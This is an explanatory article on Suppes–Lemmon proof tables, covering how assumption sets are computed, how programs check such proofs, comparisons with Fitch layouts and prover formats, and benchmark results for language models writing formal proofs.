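# Suppes–Lemmon proof tables as a format for checking language models' step-by-step reasoning

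## What does a Suppes–Lemmon proof record on each line?

A Suppes–Lemmon proof is a logical proof laid out as a table. Each line has a number, a statement, the rule and earlier lines that justify it, and the assumptions the statement still depends on. The American philosopher Patrick Suppes introduced the layout in a 1957 textbook, and the logician E. J. Lemmon built an introductory course on it in 1965. A language model might set out its reasoning in such a table, which a program could then check.

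Language models commonly work through a problem step by step in writing, before or alongside giving an answer. Researchers call this text the model's chain of thought. A correct answer is weak evidence that the steps are correct. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by striking out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, but the method is invalid. A model can also reach a correct answer through an invalid step. Such a step is hard to catch in ordinary prose, which seldom shows what each step depends on. A sentence beginning "therefore" may depend on the sentence before it, a remark two paragraphs back, a supposition the writer has since dropped, or a fact that appears nowhere in the text.

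Logicians have long distinguished whether a conclusion is true from whether it follows from its premises. In *Beginning Logic*, Lemmon (1965) gives an argument whose conclusion does not follow, although all three statements are true: Napoleon was French, all Frenchmen are Europeans, therefore Hitler was Austrian. A conclusion can also follow from a false premise, as "Napoleon was European" does from "Napoleon was German" and "all Germans are Europeans". A proof table can show whether each line follows from the assumptions listed beside it, but not whether those assumptions are true. Lemmon says outright that determining their truth is not the logician's job.

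### A proof in six lines

Let P stand for "it rains", Q for "the club cancels the match" and R for "the club refunds the tickets". P → Q means "if P then Q". The table below derives "if it rains, the club refunds the tickets" from "if it rains, the club cancels the match" and "if the club cancels the match, it refunds the tickets".

| Assumption set | Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
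| {1} | 1 | P → Q | Premise |
| {2} | 2 | Q → R | Premise |
| {3} | 3 | P | Supposition |
| {1, 3} | 4 | Q | 1, 3, modus ponens |
| {1, 2, 3} | 5 | R | 2, 4, modus ponens |
| {1, 2} | 6 | P → R | 3, 5, conditional proof |

Lines 1 and 2 are the club's two policies. Both are assumptions, so each rests on itself and has its own number on the left. Line 3 is the assumption that it rains, which also rests on itself. Line 4 applies modus ponens, the rule that derives B from "if A then B" and A. Given the cancellation policy and the rain, the club cancels the match. Line 5 applies the same rule to the refund policy and the cancellation. The cancellation came from lines 1 and 3, so the refund rests on both policies and on the rain.

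At line 6, the rain stops being an assumption and becomes the "if" part of the conclusion, so the number 3 drops out of the assumption set. Given only the two policies, if it rains, the club refunds the tickets. A reader can accept line 6 without knowing whether it is raining.

An assumption, here, is any statement that enters a proof without being derived from earlier lines. A premise is an assumption that the problem supplies and the proof keeps to the end, and a supposition is a temporary assumption, made to see what follows from it. Discharging a supposition means removing it from the list of assumptions a line rests on, as line 6 does. Textbooks use these words differently. Lemmon calls any line that a step cites a "premiss", whereas MIT CSAIL's *The system P-ND* (2014), a course handout that follows Suppes's book, labels every assumption "Premise", including temporary ones.

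A premise and a supposition look the same in the left-hand column when they first appear. Lines 1 and 3 of the table have the same form, and the same rule permits both. The difference is whether a later step discharges the assumption. Lemmon prints the first five lines as a complete proof of R from P → Q, Q → R and P, and in that proof "it rains" is a premise like the other two. Graeme Forbes continues past line 6 in his textbook chapter *Natural Deduction in Sentential Logic*, where two further uses of conditional proof discharge line 2 and then line 1. His eighth and last line is (P → Q) → ((Q → R) → (P → R)), in other letters, with nothing on its left. A line with an empty assumption set is a theorem, a statement provable from no premises.

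The two outer columns are easy to confuse because both consist largely of line numbers. The right column lists the cited lines, which are the immediate grounds for the step. The left column lists the assumption set, which contains the undischarged assumptions the line ultimately depends on. Line 5 cites lines 2 and 4 but rests on 1, 2 and 3. Line 6 cites lines 3 and 5, neither of which is in its assumption set. A reader who traced the citations back from line 6 would reach "it rains" and could easily conclude, wrongly, that the refund rule depended on rain. The distinction matters for reading research on language models that cite their steps, because most of these systems record cited lines but not assumption sets.

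### How each rule computes the assumption set

Each rule of inference determines how to compute the left-hand column from the sets already in the table, so the writer of a proof has no choice about what goes there. Lemmon's first chapter has ten rules, all listed in the table below. S(j) means the assumption set of line j, ∪ joins two sets, and the minus sign removes a number from a set if it is there. The symbol ¬ means "not", & means "and", and ∨ means "or" in the sense that allows both.

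| Rule | Cited lines | New line | Assumption set of the new line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | none | any statement, at line n | {n} |
| Modus ponens | j: A → B; k: A | B | S(j) ∪ S(k) |
| Modus tollens | j: A → B; k: ¬B | ¬A | S(j) ∪ S(k) |
| And-introduction | j: A; k: B | A & B | S(j) ∪ S(k) |
| And-elimination | j: A & B | A, or B | S(j) |
| Or-introduction | j: A | A ∨ B, or B ∨ A | S(j) |
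| Double negation | j: A, or ¬¬A | ¬¬A, or A | S(j) |
| Conditional proof | j: A, an assumption; k: B | A → B | S(k) − {j} |
| Reductio | j: A, an assumption; k: B & ¬B | ¬A | S(k) − {j} |
| Proof by cases | i: A ∨ B; j: A, an assumption; k: C; l: B, an assumption; m: C | C | S(i) ∪ (S(k) − {j}) ∪ (S(m) − {l}) |

Colin Allen, in notes for a logic course, reduces this to two cases, apart from the assumption rule: either merge the assumption sets of the cited lines, or merge them and discharge one or more assumptions. In Lemmon's system, six rules only merge and three discharge. These counts depend partly on how one chooses to formulate the rules. For example, the MIT handout has a version of proof by cases that discharges nothing. It derives (A ∨ B) → C from A → C and B → C, so any discharging has already happened in the conditional proofs of those two premises.

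Proof by cases is the most cumbersome of the ten, with five citations, and it is also where Lemmon chooses to make his point about accurate records. The example is the derivation of "Q or P" from "P or Q":

| Assumption set | Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1 | P ∨ Q | Premise |
| {2} | 2 | P | Supposition |
| {2} | 3 | Q ∨ P | 2, or-introduction |
| {4} | 4 | Q | Supposition |
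| {4} | 5 | Q ∨ P | 4, or-introduction |
| {1} | 6 | Q ∨ P | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, proof by cases |

The desired formula appears on lines 3, 5 and 6. On line 3 it rests on P and on line 5 it rests on Q, both of which are only temporary assumptions. On line 6 it rests on the premise. A reader who ignored the left-hand column, which lists these dependencies, could see the formula on line 3 and think the proof was finished.

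Reductio ad absurdum, the rule for refuting a supposition by deriving a contradiction from it, follows the same principle. Suppose the cancellation policy holds and the club has not cancelled the match.

| Assumption set | Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1 | P → Q | Premise |
| {2} | 2 | ¬Q | Premise |
| {3} | 3 | P | Supposition |
| {1, 3} | 4 | Q | 1, 3, modus ponens |
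| {1, 2, 3} | 5 | Q & ¬Q | 4, 2, and-introduction |
| {1, 2} | 6 | ¬P | 3, 5, reductio |

If it rained, the club would have cancelled; it did not cancel; so it did not rain. Line 5 shows only that the three assumptions cannot all be true, so it does not by itself rule out rain. As Forbes notes, the rule allows the writer of the proof to deny any assumption on which the contradiction rests. The writer could instead deny line 1 and conclude that the club has no such cancellation policy, and that conclusion would rest on {2, 3}. The left-hand column shows which assumptions the writer has kept.

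The same argument is written slightly differently in other books. Forbes replaces Q & ¬Q with a special sign for absurdity. The MIT handout saves a line by letting reductio cite the two contradictory lines directly. Lemmon's own modus tollens reaches ¬P from lines 1 and 2 in one step. Suppes allows the largest steps. According to Pelletier's *A History of Natural Deduction and Elementary Logic Textbooks*, his book has a rule, "T", that permits any statement that earlier lines imply by the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if" alone. With that rule, the six-line proof about refunds needs only three lines, the two premises and the conclusion. The assumption set is the same in every version. The layout fixes what each line must record but not how large a step may be, so anyone who wants a machine to check such tables must first choose a set of rules.

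Lemmon and Forbes also disagree, more subtly, about discharge. Lemmon's wording of conditional proof requires the consequent to depend on the assumption being discharged, and he remarks that the number of assumptions always falls by one. Forbes removes the assumption's number if it is there and otherwise leaves the set unchanged. He can therefore go from "it is Tuesday" to "if it rains, it is Tuesday" in three lines, without using the assumption that it rains. Under Lemmon's wording, that table is faulty. A student can easily get round the objection by joining the two statements with "and" and then deriving "it is Tuesday" from the result. The table now records that line as depending on both assumptions, so conditional proof can discharge the one about rain.

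The assumption set lists what a line "rests on", meaning the assumptions used to derive it. Those assumptions are enough to prove the conclusion, but this trick shows that some may be unnecessary. Forbes mentions that relevance logic, a branch of the subject, tries to require that a proof actually use the "if" part of a conditional, and that its systems are considerably more complicated than the classical one.

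### Each line as a complete claim

A sequent is a statement that a conclusion follows from a listed set of assumptions. Logicians write the assumptions first, then the sign ⊢, then the conclusion. Every line of the tables above converts into one if the formulas replace the numbers on the left. Line 5 of the refund proof becomes

P → Q, Q → R, P ⊢ R

and line 6 becomes

P → Q, Q → R ⊢ P → R.

On this reading, the rules operate on sequents. For any lists of assumptions Γ and Δ, modus ponens takes Γ ⊢ A → B and Δ ⊢ A and gives Γ, Δ ⊢ B. Conditional proof takes Γ, A ⊢ B and gives Γ ⊢ A → B, which moves A from the left of ⊢ to the right. The set arithmetic in the previous table is shorthand for these operations.

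Suppes–Lemmon tables are useful for checking because each line is a complete claim, correct or incorrect regardless of the lines around it. A sentence in a paragraph usually depends on its context. For example, "The club refunds the tickets" might be an outright assertion, or it might hold only in a case the writer is supposing, such as rain.

The sequent reading is also why Francis Jeffry Pelletier and Allen Hazen hesitate to call the format natural deduction, although almost every textbook does. Their *Natural Deduction Systems in Logic* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) defines natural deduction by its use of subproofs, which are stretches of argument that depend on a temporary assumption. A Suppes–Lemmon table has no subproofs, only individual lines with their own lists of assumptions, so they think the proofs are better seen as operating with sequents. They do not insist on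 this classification. Their definition is stipulated, and they grant that the system keeps the usual elimination rules, which the standard sequent calculi lack, and that to somebody working in it "it feels like natural deduction". Pelletier's history of the textbooks counts the layout as one of four ways of writing natural deduction.

The sequent reading has one exception, which comes from Suppes's own book. His rule for "there is" statements permits a step from "someone broke the window" to "α broke the window", where α is a made-up name for whoever it was. The second line has the same assumption set as the first but doesn't strictly follow from it, because nothing in the first line fixes who α is. In a passage that Pelletier quotes, Suppes accepts that not every line is a consequence of the assumptions it depends on, and he guarantees only the lines without made-up names. Lemmon's rule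 instead treats "α broke the window" as a supposition with its own number, which must be discharged before the proof ends. This makes the table longer but preserves the sequent reading.

### Where the layout came from

Natural deduction originated independently in two papers of 1934. In 1926, Jan Łukasiewicz had pointed out to his seminar in Warsaw that mathematicians make arbitrary assumptions and see where these lead, whereas the logical systems of the day started from lists of axioms. His student Stanisław Jaśkowski built a system on this observation. To keep track of an assumption, he either drew a box around everything that depended on it or prefixed the dependent lines with numerals. In Germany, Gerhard Gentzen, who knew nothing of this work, arranged proofs as trees with the assumptions at the tips. He numbered the assumptions and crossed out each number when a rule discharged the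 corresponding assumption. Gentzen wanted a formalism close to the reasoning in actual mathematical proofs, and he too thought the essential thing was to start from assumptions and later make the result independent of them.

Later textbooks differ mostly in this bookkeeping. In a 1940 textbook, W. V. Quine used line numbers in square brackets to show what a line depended on. In a 1950 textbook, he instead marked each line with one asterisk for every assumption still in force. Asterisks show how many assumptions a line is under but not which ones, so two successive suppositions at the same depth look alike, although in Quine's system a line with one fewer asterisk always separates them. In 1952, Frederic Fitch simplified Jaśkowski's boxes into the nested layout that most textbooks follow.

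Pelletier and Hazen explain Suppes's 1957 contribution as an abbreviation. In a 1936 paper, Gentzen had written natural deduction with sequents, spelling out every assumption behind every line, which is exact but very tedious to copy out. Line numbers identify the same assumptions in a fraction of the space. *Notes to Natural Deduction Systems in Logic* calls this account a rational reconstruction and doesn't claim that Suppes arrived at the idea this way. Pelletier observes that Suppes's book refers to neither Gentzen nor Jaśkowski. With line numbers, the lines that depend on an assumption can appear anywhere in the proof instead of having to be grouped together. Pelletier judges the method much superior to the numerals and asterisks, but it never became the usual one. Of 33 textbooks he compared, picked because they were on his shelf, seven use it and nineteen draw boxes or lines.

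Suppes designed his system to match "the author's conception of the most natural techniques of informal proof" (quoted in Pelletier), and he had tried out preliminary versions on classes since 1954. He later came to doubt part of this approach. In *Direct Inference in English*, Suppes (1981) describes the standard classroom routine, in which students translate English sentences into the notation of predicate logic and then apply the rules, and calls it mistaken in fundamental ways. His main complaint was about the syntax of the notation. This complaint is relevant to any attempt to put a chain of thought into this format, because a model's sentences have to become formulas, or something like them, before the rules apply.

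Lemmon credited the rules to Gentzen and their detailed formulation to Suppes. He shared Suppes's wish for naturalness, and said that conditional proof imitates exactly what people do when they suppose something for the sake of argument. But he put more weight than Suppes on settling disputes. Anyone who rejects the conclusion of a tabular proof has to name the wrong line and explain the error, just as it is idle to disagree with a sum without finding the slip in it. Lemmon noted that a machine can do sums as well as check them, whereas at that stage of his book he had no mechanical way to find proofs. He wrote that, "once discovered, a machine could certify them as valid".

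## How does a program check the table, and what does the assumption column add?

To check a Suppes–Lemmon table, a program reads the lines in order and runs the same tests on each. It doesn't have to find a proof, and it makes no use of what the letters stand for. For each line, it performs five steps:

1. Parse the formula, turning the string of symbols into a structure with a main connective and its parts. A line with a missing bracket fails here.
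2. Look up the cited lines. Each has to exist and come earlier in the table, which prevents two lines from supporting each other in a circle.
3. Match the formulas against the rule's pattern. For modus ponens, one cited formula must have the form "if A then B", the other must be A, and the new formula must be B.
4. Test the rule's side conditions, which are restrictions beyond the shape of the formulas. Conditional proof, for example, requires the line it discharges to be an assumption.
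5. Recompute the assumption set from the sets of the cited lines, and compare it with the set written on the left.

After checking each line, the program checks that the last formula is the required conclusion and that its assumption set contains no assumptions other than the problem's premises. The whole check consists of lookups, comparisons and set operations, with no searching.

A program may fail to parse a proof because it misread a symbol, even if the reasoning is correct. The website *Symbolic Logic Tools* checks typed proofs and photographs of handwritten ones. It has users confirm its reading of a photograph before it checks the proof.

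The six-line proof about refunds shows what the tests catch. Each row below plants one fault in it and leaves the rest correct.

| Fault | What the writer puts | Where the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule | Line 4 is Q, from "1, 3, modus tollens" | Matching the pattern |
| Wrong set | Line 5 has {2, 4} on the left | Comparing the assumption sets |
| Supposition never discharged | The proof stops at line 5, R | Comparing the result with the problem |

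Modus tollens needs ¬Q on one of its cited lines and yields ¬P, so line 4 doesn't fit the rule. Q does follow from lines 1 and 3 by modus ponens, but the checker rejects the line because it tests only whether the named rule permits the step. A rejected line in a model's proof may therefore follow from earlier lines but cite the wrong rule.

Line 5 has the correct formula and justification but the wrong assumption set. It lists {2, 4}, which a writer would get by copying the cited line numbers into the left column, but the program computes {2} ∪ {1, 3} = {1, 2, 3}. A program that keeps checking after this error should use the set it computed, because using {2, 4} would make it reject line 6, which is correct.

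When the proof stops at line 5, every line passes all five steps. The five lines would correctly answer a problem with three premises, but this problem gives only two, and R still depends on the assumption that it rains. To detect the extra assumption, a checker needs the problem as well as the table.

In *A Computational Toolkit for Engagement and Scalable Assessment in a Large Logic Course*, Watt (2026) runs a checker called Logicat on the same six-line argument. Logicat serves a logic course at the University of Waterloo, and each line of its proofs is a sequent that lists its assumptions in full. Logicat accepts the correct version. In a faulty version, the second line wrongly presents B as one of the assumptions A → B, B → C and A, and Logicat stops there and identifies the line. Watt wanted such a tool because students often write an early line that doesn't follow and then build several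 more on it, and graders can miss the error in a pile of handwritten work.

### Can the program fill in the column itself?

If the program recomputes every assumption set anyway, the writer may not need to supply them. *Dependency and Scope*, Halvorson's draft paper on the layouts of Lemmon and Fitch, proves that one can delete the whole left-hand column and recover it from the justifications, because the rules leave only one way to fill it in. Halvorson calls the result elementary but thinks nobody had stated it before. His program recovers the column with a function of about a dozen lines.

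To recover the assumption sets, a program needs the rule and any assumption it discharges, as well as the cited lines. Line 6 of the refund proof cites lines 3 and 5. From those numbers alone, a program couldn't determine whether to merge their assumption sets into {1, 2, 3} or also remove the 3, leaving {1, 2}. A model that cites its earlier steps therefore gives enough information to compute the assumption sets only if its argument makes no temporary suppositions, or if the model also marks each discharge.

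Halvorson concludes that the column's purpose in teaching is to make students compute it. Having a language model write the column could test the model in the same way. A wrong set of assumptions beside a correct justification doesn't invalidate the proof, but it shows that the model wrote down the wrong dependencies.

The written column can also expose a wrong citation. In the earlier proof of "Q or P" from "P or Q", the formula Q ∨ P appears on line 3 resting on {2}, on line 5 resting on {4} and on line 6 resting on {1}. If the writer adds a seventh line that uses this formula but mistakenly cites line 3 instead of line 6, the rule's pattern still matches. The program computes a set containing 2 where the writer has put 1, and reports the mismatch on line 7. Without a written column, it would accept line 7 as a valid step under the supposition P, and the mistake would surface only at the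 end of the proof, as an undischarged supposition.

### A rule that depends on the assumption set

A program can recompute the assumption sets, but it still needs them because some rules have side conditions about which assumptions a line depends on. The main example is universal introduction, the rule for concluding that something holds of everything.

G(a) means "Ann has a ticket" and ∀xG(x) means "everyone has a ticket". Universal elimination goes from ∀xG(x) to G(a). Universal introduction goes from G(a) to ∀xG(x), which is legitimate only if "Ann" stands for an arbitrary person. Mathematicians reason like this when they begin "let n be any even number" and end with a result about all even numbers. The rule's side condition makes "arbitrary" precise by requiring that the name not occur in any assumption on which the cited line rests, and that it not remain in the conclusion.

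Without this condition, a writer could assume that Ann is late, conclude that everyone is late, and discharge the assumption to get "if Ann is late, everyone is late", which would rest on no assumptions. The formulas fit the patterns of both rules, so the step to "everyone is late" fails the check only because the line "Ann is late" rests on itself, which is an assumption about Ann.

Halvorson uses universal introduction to compare Lemmon's layout with Fitch's. Fitch's layout has no assumption column. A supposition opens a subproof, which the writer marks with a vertical line or an indent, and discharging the supposition closes the subproof. A line's scope consists of the premises and the suppositions of every subproof around it. In Halvorson's example below, F(a) means "Ann is late", and the last column lists the scope each line would have in Fitch's layout.

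| Assumption set | Line | Formula | Justification | Scope in Fitch's layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1 | ∀xG(x) | Premise | {1} |
| {2} | 2 | F(a) | Supposition | {1, 2} |
| {1} | 3 | G(a) | 1, universal elimination | {1, 2} |
| {1} | 4 | ∀yG(y) | 3, universal introduction | {1, 2} |
| {1, 2} | 5 | F(a) & ∀yG(y) | 2, 4, and-introduction | {1, 2} |
| {1} | 6 | F(a) → (F(a) & ∀yG(y)) | 2, 5, conditional proof | {1} |

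Line 4 repeats line 1 with a different variable, so the argument is roundabout, but it is correct. Line 3 rests on line 1 alone, and line 1 doesn't mention Ann. But in Fitch's layout, lines 3 and 4 are inside the subproof that supposes Ann is late. Fitch's version of the rule bars any name that occurs in an assumption in scope, so it rejects line 4. The assumptions in scope always include the line's assumption set, but may also include suppositions that weren't used to derive the line.

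Replacing G(a) with G(b) on line 3, where b is a new name, fixes the proof. Because b does not appear in any assumption, line 4 then satisfies Fitch's condition, and the other lines stay the same. The same results are provable in both layouts.

Halvorson considers whether Fitch's rule could refer to the assumptions a line uses instead of those in scope, but objects that a Fitch proof doesn't record which assumptions each line uses. This is a limitation of the notation more than of a checking program, which could compute those assumptions before testing the side condition. Halvorson's own translation from Fitch to Lemmon computes the exact assumption set of every line in a Fitch proof.

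Halvorson also writes that universal introduction is the only one of the 21 rules in his system with a condition on assumptions. This seems to be an undercount, because existential elimination has one too. That rule reasons from "someone broke the window" by giving the culprit a made-up name, which must not appear in the remaining assumptions. He describes this condition as having the same form as the one on universal introduction. The Python library unicode_fol_kit, which checks Fitch-style proofs, tests both rules against the assumptions in scope.

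### A table with no line-for-line Fitch version

Every Fitch proof becomes a Lemmon table if one removes the subproof markings and computes the sets. The reverse doesn't always work. Halvorson gives this correct table, which no Fitch proof can reproduce line for line:

| Assumption set | Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1 | P | Supposition |
| {2} | 2 | Q | Supposition |
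| {1, 2} | 3 | P & Q | 1, 2, and-introduction |
| {2} | 4 | P → (P & Q) | 1, 3, conditional proof |
| {} | 5 | Q → (P → (P & Q)) | 2, 4, conditional proof |

In Fitch's layout, the subproof that starts at line 2 is inside the one that starts at line 1, so it has to close first. The table discharges P at line 4 while Q is still in force, which Fitch's layout doesn't allow unless the first two lines are swapped.

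If a writer assumes Q and then derives a line from P alone before discharging Q, Fitch's layout places that line in Q's subproof, and the writer can't cite it after the subproof closes. In a Lemmon table, every line remains available, because discharging Q removes it only from the new line's assumption set.

Halvorson's program first tries a line-for-line translation. If that fails, it rebuilds the proof as a tree, deriving a line again each time another line uses it, which can make the proof exponentially longer. He conjectures, but has not proved, that this method and renaming variables together handle every correct table.

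These two problems may not matter much in practice. Halvorson transcribed sixteen student proofs from photographs. The parser rejected two because they cited the wrong number of lines for a rule, and the other fourteen all had line-for-line Fitch versions. In a separate set of 78 test cases, 25 proofs translated directly into Fitch's layout, and translating each one back reproduced the original.

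A proof can come back unchanged even if its Fitch version was faulty. In two cases, the program put a premise inside a subproof, which Fitch's layout doesn't allow. The recomputed sets were still correct, because the calculation doesn't depend on where a line stands. Halvorson noticed the first case only by looking at the printed proof, and then added a separate layout check.

### Why testing entailment can't replace discharge

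A checker could instead ignore the named rules and test whether the cited lines entail the new one, meaning that the new line must be true if they all are. It can do this with a solver, a program that decides whether a set of formulas can all be true together. The entailment holds if the cited formulas can't all be true while the new formula is false. This test would accept the refund proof even with "modus tollens" written on line 4, since Q follows from the cited lines.

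*Semantic Derivation Verification* (Sutcliffe, 2006) describes GDV, a verifier that sends the steps of a computer-generated proof to a trusted theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs. *Practical Proof Checking* explains that this is feasible because each step is substantially easier to prove than the whole theorem. But Sutcliffe cautions that a verifier may also have to check whether the inferences fit together properly.

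Testing whether a line follows from the formulas it cites is not enough to justify discharging an assumption. Line 6 of the refund proof, "if it rains, the club refunds the tickets", cites "it rains" and "the club refunds the tickets". Those two statements entail line 6, so the step passes. However, the refund on line 5 rests on both policies and on the rain. A line that follows from its cited lines also follows from all of their assumptions together, so the test supports the set {1, 2, 3} but gives no reason to remove the 3, which is the rain. Conditional proof can remove it because the rule uses the whole sequent on line 5, including the assumptions behind the refund, while the entailment test uses only the formula "the club refunds the tickets".

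The test is even less informative for reductio. The cited lines include Q & ¬Q, and a contradiction entails every statement, so the test would accept "it rained" as well as the correct conclusion, "it did not rain".

Universal introduction causes the opposite error. "Ann has a ticket" doesn't entail "everyone has a ticket", so the test rejects line 4 of Halvorson's example even though that line is correct.

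A checker could instead test whether the assumptions listed on the left entail the line. unicode_fol_kit does something similar for several non-classical logics, using the assumptions in scope. The test handles discharge correctly, since the two policies do entail line 6 of the refund proof without the rain assumption. But the solver has to prove each line directly from the assumptions, which loses the advantage of small steps. A line can also cite irrelevant lines and still pass, as long as those lines exist and are available.

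Another solution is to write the supposition into every line that depends on it, as an "if". The refund proof then needs no suppositions:

| Line | Formula | Follows from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P → Q | Premise |
| 2 | Q → R | Premise |
| 3 | P → P | Nothing; it is a logical truth |
| 4 | P → Q | 1, 3 |
| 5 | P → R | 2, 4 |

"It rains" has become "if it rains, it rains", and "the club refunds the tickets" has become "if it rains, the club refunds the tickets". Each line now follows from the lines it cites, and no assumptions are left to discharge. In this short example, line 4 repeats line 1. The drawback is that lines get longer, since a line under three suppositions has to include all three.

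GDV uses the "if" form only for steps that discharge an assumption. It adds each discharged assumption to the cited line as a precondition, according to *Verification with GDV*, a set of slides from TPTP, a project that maintains a problem library and file format for theorem provers. For reductio, the cited line becomes "if P, then Q and not Q", which entails ¬P but not every statement. TPTP's file format has an optional assumptions field for each line, and GDV checks that assumptions pass from cited lines to the lines derived from them and that the proof discharges them all. Urban, Trac and colleagues (2007) point out in *Combining Mizar and TPTP Semantic Presentation Tools* that a theorem prover on its own checks only the steps of logical consequence. The TPTP rules for acceptable proofs now require assumptions to be passed along and discharged.

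The developers tested GDV on 252 proofs translated from Mizar, a system in which mathematicians write proofs for a computer to check. TPTP's *GDV Pass* reports that all 1,303 checks of discharge steps succeeded. Of 6,765 ordinary steps, the prover confirmed 6,705 within a ten-second limit and could neither prove nor disprove the other 60. On these proofs, assumption bookkeeping was easier to verify than some ordinary inferences.

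### The same bookkeeping in other proof software

Many proof systems keep only one of the table's two outer columns, the one that lists assumptions. Provers built in the style of an early system called LCF represent a theorem as a data object containing a conclusion and the assumptions it rests on. Only a small set of functions, one for each rule, can create these objects. *LCF-style Natural Deduction* (Pressey, 2022) sketches such a prover in a few dozen lines of Python-like code. The function for suppositions takes a formula and returns a theorem with that formula as both its conclusion and its only assumption. The function for modus ponens merges the assumptions of two theorems, and the one for conditional proof removes an assumption.

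Pressey's worked example derives the refund result and then discharges the two policies as well, ending with no assumptions, as Forbes does in his textbook. A final function confirms that no assumptions remain and that the conclusion is the intended one. The theorem object doesn't store which earlier theorems produced it. That record is unnecessary because running the program checks each step, and a step that breaks a rule raises an error and produces no theorem.

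Lemmon and Forbes disagree about whether a proof may discharge an assumption it hasn't used, and software designers have to decide this too. Pressey's function follows Lemmon and stops with an error if the assumption is missing. The corresponding function in HOL, a widely used prover, is *DISCH*. It follows Forbes: according to its manual page, the formula need not be among the assumptions. HOL also removes every copy of the discharged formula, because it identifies assumptions by their content. A table identifies them by line number, so if a writer supposes P on two lines, discharging one leaves the other in force.

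Alethe, a format in which solvers write out proofs for other programs to check, keeps the right-hand column but has no assumption column. Each step has a name, a rule and a "premises" field listing the steps it cites. Suppositions go into subproofs, as in Fitch's layout. *Proof slicing*, part of the documentation for the Alethe proof checker Carcara, gives an example in which the step that closes a subproof also has a "discharge" field naming the supposition it removes. Alethe's release notes specify that assumptions may appear only at the start of the proof or immediately after the command that opens a subproof, so a checker can tell from the nesting which assumptions are in force.

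Hans-Jörg gives a short example in *Restructure sections*, a revision of the Alethe specification. The subproof starts with the assumption that 2 + 2 = 5. Its next steps are 2 + 2 = 4, by calculation, and then 4 = 5. The closing step is "either 2 + 2 is not 5 or 4 = 5", which means "if 2 + 2 = 5, then 4 = 5". Hans-Jörg notes that such subproofs reduce to ordinary steps if one writes the assumptions into each step, which is the "if" method again.

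unicode_fol_kit also takes proofs without an assumption column, but it works out the assumptions in scope at each line and passes them to the function for whichever rule the line names. Its documentation explains that whether a discharge step is correct depends on this list, so checking that the cited lines entail the new one isn't enough. Most of the functions ignore the list. The ones for universal introduction and existential elimination use it to test their side conditions.

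A comment in the source code explains how this test could fail. In this library, universal introduction cites a whole subproof. Suppose the subproof begins by assuming P(e), "e has property P", and the writer closes it by concluding that everything has property P. P(e) is no longer in force outside the subproof, so the list of assumptions doesn't mention e and the side condition appears to hold. The program would then certify, from no premises, that everything has property P. To prevent this, the library doesn't allow universal introduction on a subproof that makes an assumption. In a Suppes–Lemmon table, the ordinary side condition is enough, because universal introduction cites the line P(e) itself. That line has its own number in its assumption set, so the check finds e in an assumption and rejects the step.

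## How well do language models write proofs that a program can check?

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, tested 24 language models on ProofGrid, a benchmark of 15 tasks in which models write, check and complete formal proofs and a program grades the answers. Most of the tasks use NDL, a proof language simple enough to describe in a few pages of a prompt. The problems are logical formulas with no subject matter, so memorized facts give a model little help, and ProofGrid doesn't measure how well a model translates prose into logic.

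In NDL, the refund proof takes four lines. The premises P → Q and Q → R have the names premise-1 and premise-2, and "mp" is modus ponens:

```
assume P {
  Q BY mp on premise-1, P;
  R BY mp on premise-2, Q
}
```

Each step inside the braces gives its conclusion, the rule it uses and the formulas it cites. The word "assume" introduces an assumption. The closing brace discharges it, and the block counts as a proof of P → R.

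The program checks each step against an assumption base, which contains every formula the proof may use at that point: the premises, the open suppositions and the conclusions derived so far. The table below compares the assumption base with the assumption sets from the Suppes–Lemmon version of the same proof.

| Step | Change to NDL's assumption base | Assumption set of the same line |
|---|---|---|
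| Premises | starts with P → Q and Q → R | {1} and {2} |
| assume P | adds P | {3} |
| Q | adds Q | {1, 3} |
| R | adds R | {1, 2, 3} |
| Closing brace | removes P, Q and R; adds P → R | {1, 2} |

The assumption base belongs to a point in the proof, rather than to one line as an assumption set does, and it lists what the next step may cite, including derived formulas such as Q. It doesn't show that Q depends on the cancellation policy but not on the refund policy. Once the block closes, later steps can't cite Q or R, as in Fitch's layout. Models taking the NDL tests therefore cite formulas and mark suppositions but never write an assumption set, though a program could compute one for each step.

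### Tasks and grading

Proof writing is the most direct test. A model gets premises and a goal, and has to produce the proof. In proof checking, it gets a finished proof and must find the first error, if there is one. ProofGrid also has tasks in which the model must restore a correct proof that has been damaged. Masking hides individual formulas and rule names, and gap-filling removes whole stretches of the proof. Any repair that produces a working proof counts, even if it differs from the original.

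The 24 models range from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B to Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 was tested on only some of the hardest tasks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since, so the best scores below are probably out of date.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou graded the written proofs twice, once with a strict checker and once with a forgiving one, because the strict checker can reject a whole proof over a small error. In one attempt, Gemini 2.5 Pro explained a correct strategy in English but made such an error at the start of the formal proof. NDL reads p & q & r as p & (q & r), so taking the left part gives p, but Gemini wrote p & q. The forgiving checker repairs this and continues, as it does after a missing semicolon, a dropped double negation, or B & A in place of A & B. It stops at the first serious error, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow from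 the assumption base, or and-elimination applied to an "or" statement. The repairs are meant to preserve soundness, so that a proof that passes still establishes its conclusion.

The table gives the percentage of proofs that passed each checker on three writing tasks, for eight of the models.

| Model | Short proofs, strict / forgiving | Circuit proofs, strict / forgiving | Combinatorial proofs, strict / forgiving |
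|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 99 | 44 / 94 | 67 / 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93 / 99 | 10 / 14 | 41 / 44 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 / 98 | 12 / 87 | 49 / 53 |
| GPT-5 | 62 / 92 | 3 / 41 | 33 / 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 / 94 | 3 / 36 | 29 / 33 |
| o3 | 53 / 80 | 6 / 39 | 19 / 22 |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | 21 / 60 | 0 / 9 | 2 / 13 |
| GPT-4o | 10 / 15 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |

The best models write correct proofs for nearly all of the problems with short proofs. These 400 problems typically involve three letters, and the median length of the shortest correct proof any model found for each was 19 lines.

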